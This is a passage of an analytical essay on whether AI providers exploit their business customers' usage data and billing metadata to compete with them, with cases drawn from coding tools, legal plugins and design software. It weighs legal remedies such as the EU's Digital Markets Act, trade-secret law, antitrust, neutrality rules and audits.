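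Mike Krieger, then Anthropic's chief product officer, gave a compatible account in The Verge's *Anthropic's plan to win the AI race* in March 2025. He said Anthropic already had the idea for such products when he joined, but its models weren't yet good enough. Both accounts come from people with an interest in the answer. (Casey Newton, who interviewed Cherny for Platformer, discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.) But the rival products were on public sale, so Anthropic could have got the idea without reading anyone's prompts.

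Anthropic's billing records would have shown even more clearly how much people would pay for help with code. *The Quiet, Galactic Ambitions of Cursor CEO Michael Truell* (Goel and Rollet, 2026) cites an employee who said Cursor had once accounted for roughly 40% to 50% of Anthropic's revenue. Even if the true figure was half that, Anthropic's managers must have noticed. Billing records are the simplest form of usage metadata, and no contract could have kept Anthropic from seeing its own.

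Cursor also helped Anthropic directly in 2025, when Anthropic gave it early access to models and used its feedback to improve them, according to Forbes' *Cursor Goes To War For AI Coding Dominance* (2026). This is the clearest public case of a customer's knowledge improving a competing product, because Claude Code runs on the same models. However, Cursor gave the feedback knowingly and got the better models too, so the arrangement became a problem for it only when Anthropic also competed for its users.

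It isn't clear how candid Anthropic was about this. Krieger says he called Cursor's chief executive and nearly all the leading coding customers before the launch, and that he saw Claude Code as complementary to their products. One person familiar with the talks told Goel and Rollet that Anthropic executives had described Claude Code to Cursor as more of a research effort than a major commercial push. Both accounts could be accurate if Claude Code's success surprised its makers.

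By February 2026, Claude Code's revenue had reached an annual rate of $2.5 billion, about half a billion more than Cursor's. Bratton reports in *Anthropic's Claude Code Reigns Despite Rising Interest in Codex, Open-Source Models* that companies had moved to it "en masse". Cursor still doubled its revenue to an annual rate of $4 billion over the following months, so Mohiuddin was right that it had survived. Price may explain more of Claude Code's success than data does. A person who had seen an analysis of its costs told Forbes that a $200 monthly subscription could use about $5,000 of computing. A company buying its models from Anthropic would struggle to match that discount.

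Cursor's data may be more valuable than anything its model suppliers could collect, because Cursor can see which edits programmers keep and the suppliers usually can't. Elon Musk said that SpaceX's Grok models improved significantly after training on "a lot" of Cursor data, and Semafor's *SpaceX wins big with Cursor* expects this data to help SpaceX compete with Anthropic and OpenAI. Musk was promoting his own product, but if he is right, a company can use usage data from its rivals' customer to catch up with them.

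### Law and design

Anthropic's first legal plugin, an add-on for Claude, automated contract review and the sorting of non-disclosure agreements. Investors saw it as a threat, and shares in Thomson Reuters fell by roughly 16% and those in RELX, which owns LexisNexis, by 14%, according to The Daily Upside's *Anthropic Claude's Legal Plugin Poses AI Threat to Big Law's Billable Hours*. In May, Anthropic released 12 more plugins, covering areas such as employment law and litigation.

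Anthropic could have decided to enter law from public information alone. Several companies already sold AI tools to lawyers, and Reuters' *Anthropic expands Claude's AI tools for law firms, lawyers* (2026) describes intensifying competition to build tools for professionals. Private statistics would have been more useful for choosing the 12 areas, because they could show, for example, that questions about employment contracts were growing twice as fast as questions about patents. In The Global Legal Post's *Anthropic extends legal reach with launch of 12 Claude practice area plugins*, Pike said, "We are meeting our customers, platform partners and users where they are." He did not say how Anthropic knew this, so his explanation is consistent with the use of either public information or private statistics.

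Anthropic evidently didn't have each firm's methods, because it asks for them. LawSites' *Anthropic Goes All In on Legal* (2026) reports that every new plugin starts with a setup interview about the team's playbooks, attitude to risk, house style and who has to approve what. This supports the reply about tacit knowledge, but it also creates a risk, because the firm sets out in order what someone would otherwise have to piece together from thousands of prompts. Anthropic's confidentiality clause protects a business customer's answers, but a lawyer who gave the same answers in a personal account with training switched on would have much less protection.

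Established legal companies chose to work with Anthropic as well as compete with it. Harvey, a start-up that sells AI tools to lawyers, built a connection through which people can use its legal workflows inside Claude, according to Legal IT Insider's *From market meltdown to strategic realignment* (2026). LexisNexis made its legal data available similarly. The connection lets Harvey reach more lawyers, but its results appear in Claude conversations. LexisNexis faces less risk because a rival can't reproduce its whole database from a few thousand answers.

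In design, the obvious conflict came from a board seat rather than customer traffic. Krieger sat on the board of Figma, which makes design software, until 14 April 2026. Three days later, Anthropic launched Claude Design, and Figma's shares fell by 7%, according to DesignRush (2026). A board member can learn a company's plans directly, and would usually learn far more that way than from the company's prompts. There is no public evidence that Krieger passed anything on. In Sources' *Anthropic's hunt to find the next Claude Code*, he says that Claude Design makes mock-ups for people who aren't designers, whereas Figma suits polished work by teams. Tools that turn a description into a picture or a web page were already common, so Anthropic didn't need private data to think of Claude Design.

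Providers can also learn about customers' businesses through staff who work with them. According to Semafor, the "forward-deployed engineers" whom AI labs send to help customers use their models return with a detailed understanding of how banks or retailers operate. A rule about stored prompts wouldn't cover knowledge gained this way.

The risk that a provider will cut off a customer's access is better documented. In June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI would buy the coding company Windsurf, Anthropic gave Windsurf less than five days' notice that it would lose most of its direct access to Claude models.

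*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's Jared Kaplan as saying "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor after SpaceX's acquisition of the company, and proposed to end access on 12 November. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says the company couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before.

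Neither cut-off required any customer data. Ramzanali and Rajan treat lost access as having already happened, but list copycat products built from customer data only among harms that "could emerge". Cursor seems to see its position similarly. In January 2026, its co-founder Michael Truell called an emergency meeting and told staff that Cursor needed to build its own model, although he praises Anthropic as a platform for "lasting businesses" in Anthropic's marketing piece *A conversation with Cursor on building coding agents for professional developers*.

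### Whether totals alone give an unfair advantage

The Information's Aaron Holmes and Rocket Drew argue that the real threat to customers comes from high-level usage data and chats that customers choose to share, and is subtler than copying. The market record fits this view, since knowing where demand is growing is more useful to a company deciding what to sell than any one customer's text.

Suppose the contract tool's supplier spends $10,000 a month on a model in January and $80,000 in June. If companies like this usually spend a quarter of their revenue on models, the provider can estimate the supplier's June sales at $320,000. With the same figures for 40 legal suppliers, it could see which services are growing, how many customers stay, and how far usage falls after a price rise. A new competitor would have to pay for market research to get rougher estimates.

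This advantage is small when the market leader is well known. Harvey's president announced on X that the number of tokens its platform processed had risen 14-fold in six months, and two corporate card companies, Ramp and Brex, have data on what businesses spend on Cursor. The advantage is much larger with a little-known 12-person supplier, because its provider may be the only outsider who knows how fast it is growing.

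It isn't always unfair for a company to have data on the businesses it competes with. Supermarkets see how well each brand sells before they launch their own versions, and most people accept this. The AI case is more troubling because customers can't withhold their usage figures, which the provider needs for billing, and because the provider also sets the price of the model their products depend on. It seems fair for a provider to use industry-wide totals to plan computing capacity, but not to use one customer's growth and estimated margins to decide when to undercut it, even if nobody reads the customer's prompts.

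A provider could remove much of the advantage it gets from seeing customer traffic by limiting its product staff to the usage statistics it publishes. Customers would then see the same evidence of demand, though they would still lack the provider's money and cheaper access to the model. Anthropic already publishes some usage statistics in its Economic Index.

### The Amazon precedent

European regulators have dealt with a similar conflict in online shopping. Amazon runs a marketplace for independent sellers and also sells its own goods there. The European Commission accused it of using non-public data about those sellers to guide its own retail decisions. Amazon committed to stop, and in December 2022 the Commission made Amazon's commitments binding, which ended the case without a ruling that Amazon had broken the law.

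The EU's Digital Markets Act turned this commitment into a general rule. Article 6(2) forbids a "gatekeeper", a large platform that the Commission has designated, from using its business users' non-public data to compete with them. This covers aggregated data and anything the platform can infer from their commercial activity, so the rule is much broader than a promise not to train on prompts. If it applied to AI models, a provider couldn't use the supplier's spending to plan a rival contract tool.

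Dinneen and Vagle point out that the Act's list of regulated services doesn't include AI services as such. It does include cloud computing and virtual assistants, so the rule might reach some AI products if the Commission designated the platforms that offer them. They also say that EU cases can take years and that companies often carry out voluntary commitments only in part. A provider could enter a market, win most of the customers and settle the case afterwards.

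The comparison has other limits. Amazon's sellers gave it prices and sales figures, which show what to stock, whereas an AI provider may also hold the customer's method. The rule targets the use of data to compete with the customer. A provider that used customers' corrections to improve a model for everyone might argue that it wasn't competing with anyone, even though the better model would help its own legal product. Amazon offered its commitments in response to an investigation of how it used sellers' data, but no authority has published a comparable investigation of an AI provider.

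### Remedies

A contract that lists the provider's permitted uses of metadata is the quickest remedy, because it doesn't need a new law. It could allow billing, security and capacity planning, but not product planning. A large bank could probably negotiate this, but a small supplier has to accept the standard terms. Dinneen and Vagle suggest a legal safe harbour that would let companies share the data protections they have negotiated without breaking competition law. They say AI labs have offered customers better terms after other customers' protections became known, so the safe harbour might help small companies too.

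Separating safety staff from product staff would help prevent a provider from using safety data, which it has the best reason to keep, to compete with customers. Investment banks similarly separate employees who advise on takeovers from those who trade shares. An AI provider would need separate storage and access rights for safety data, and safety reviewers would need managers whose pay didn't depend on product sales. The provider would also have to control what reviewers pass on. They could give model developers a revised test score, for example, but not a summary of how law firms structure their prompts. Clusters that the safety team makes from customer traffic would need the same protection as the original text.

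Separating researchers from product teams would be a change for a company like Anthropic. Krieger told The Verge in 2025 that its researchers talked to product teams "all the time" and that he hoped to preserve a culture without many silos. Free discussion probably helps Anthropic build better products, but it also makes it harder to show that a useful idea didn't come from a customer's flagged conversation. Separation is least disruptive if it applies only to the few people who read customer content, because everyone else can still talk freely.

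Product teams usually have to query a database to get usage figures, so outside auditors could test whether the separation works by checking who ran those queries. Before a provider launched a legal product, for example, an auditor could check which employees had looked up law firms' traffic or spending in the previous year and compare the results with the documents used to approve the product. Dinneen and Vagle note that the EU's AI Act already requires providers to document how they train general-purpose models, but a training record wouldn't show how a company chose its next product.

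Trade-secret law can protect a specific method if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A law firm's unpublished indemnity formula could qualify if the firm sent it under a confidentiality clause, but the firm might lose protection by sending it without one. In court, the firm would have to identify the exact secret, not just claim that its two million words of prompts contained something valuable. Dinneen and Vagle think this requirement would defeat many claims, because the value often comes from combining ordinary information that isn't secret.

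Even a firm that won in court might not get its secret removed from the model. A court can order a provider to delete files or stop using a method, but Dinneen and Vagle doubt a judge would order a whole model destroyed over one customer's secret. They suggest a court might make the provider pay royalties instead.

US antitrust law offers customers less help, because it mainly protects competition rather than individual competitors. When a provider demands data as a condition of access, it usually isn't yet competing with the customer, so the customer can't claim that a rival is shutting it out. When the provider later launches a rival product, a court will probably see one more competitor as good for buyers. Dinneen and Vagle think the customer would need to show a dangerous probability that the provider would monopolise the new market. FTC staff take a somewhat broader view and have warned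 that a provider that appropriates business customers' competitively significant information may be using an unfair method of competition, but no court has tested this view against an AI provider.

Ramzanali and Rajan propose a neutrality rule that would bar a provider from unreasonably discriminating between similar customers, or between customers and its own products, in access, speed, price or quality. They say this would have prevented Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf. But a provider could treat every customer equally and still study all their data, so preventing that would require a separate restriction on data use.

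US telephone carriers inevitably learn whom their customers call and when, and the law already bars them from using this information for marketing or other lines of business without consent. Dinneen and Vagle suggest a similar duty for AI providers, with damages fixed by law so that a customer wouldn't have to prove exactly how much profit it lost. The damages would have to be large enough to make up for the low chance of discovering a breach. If a provider gained $50 million from a breach and had a 5% chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed $1 billion to make obeying the rule cheaper. Audits that raised the chance to 50% would reduce the necessary penalty to just over $100 million, which a court is much more likely to impose.
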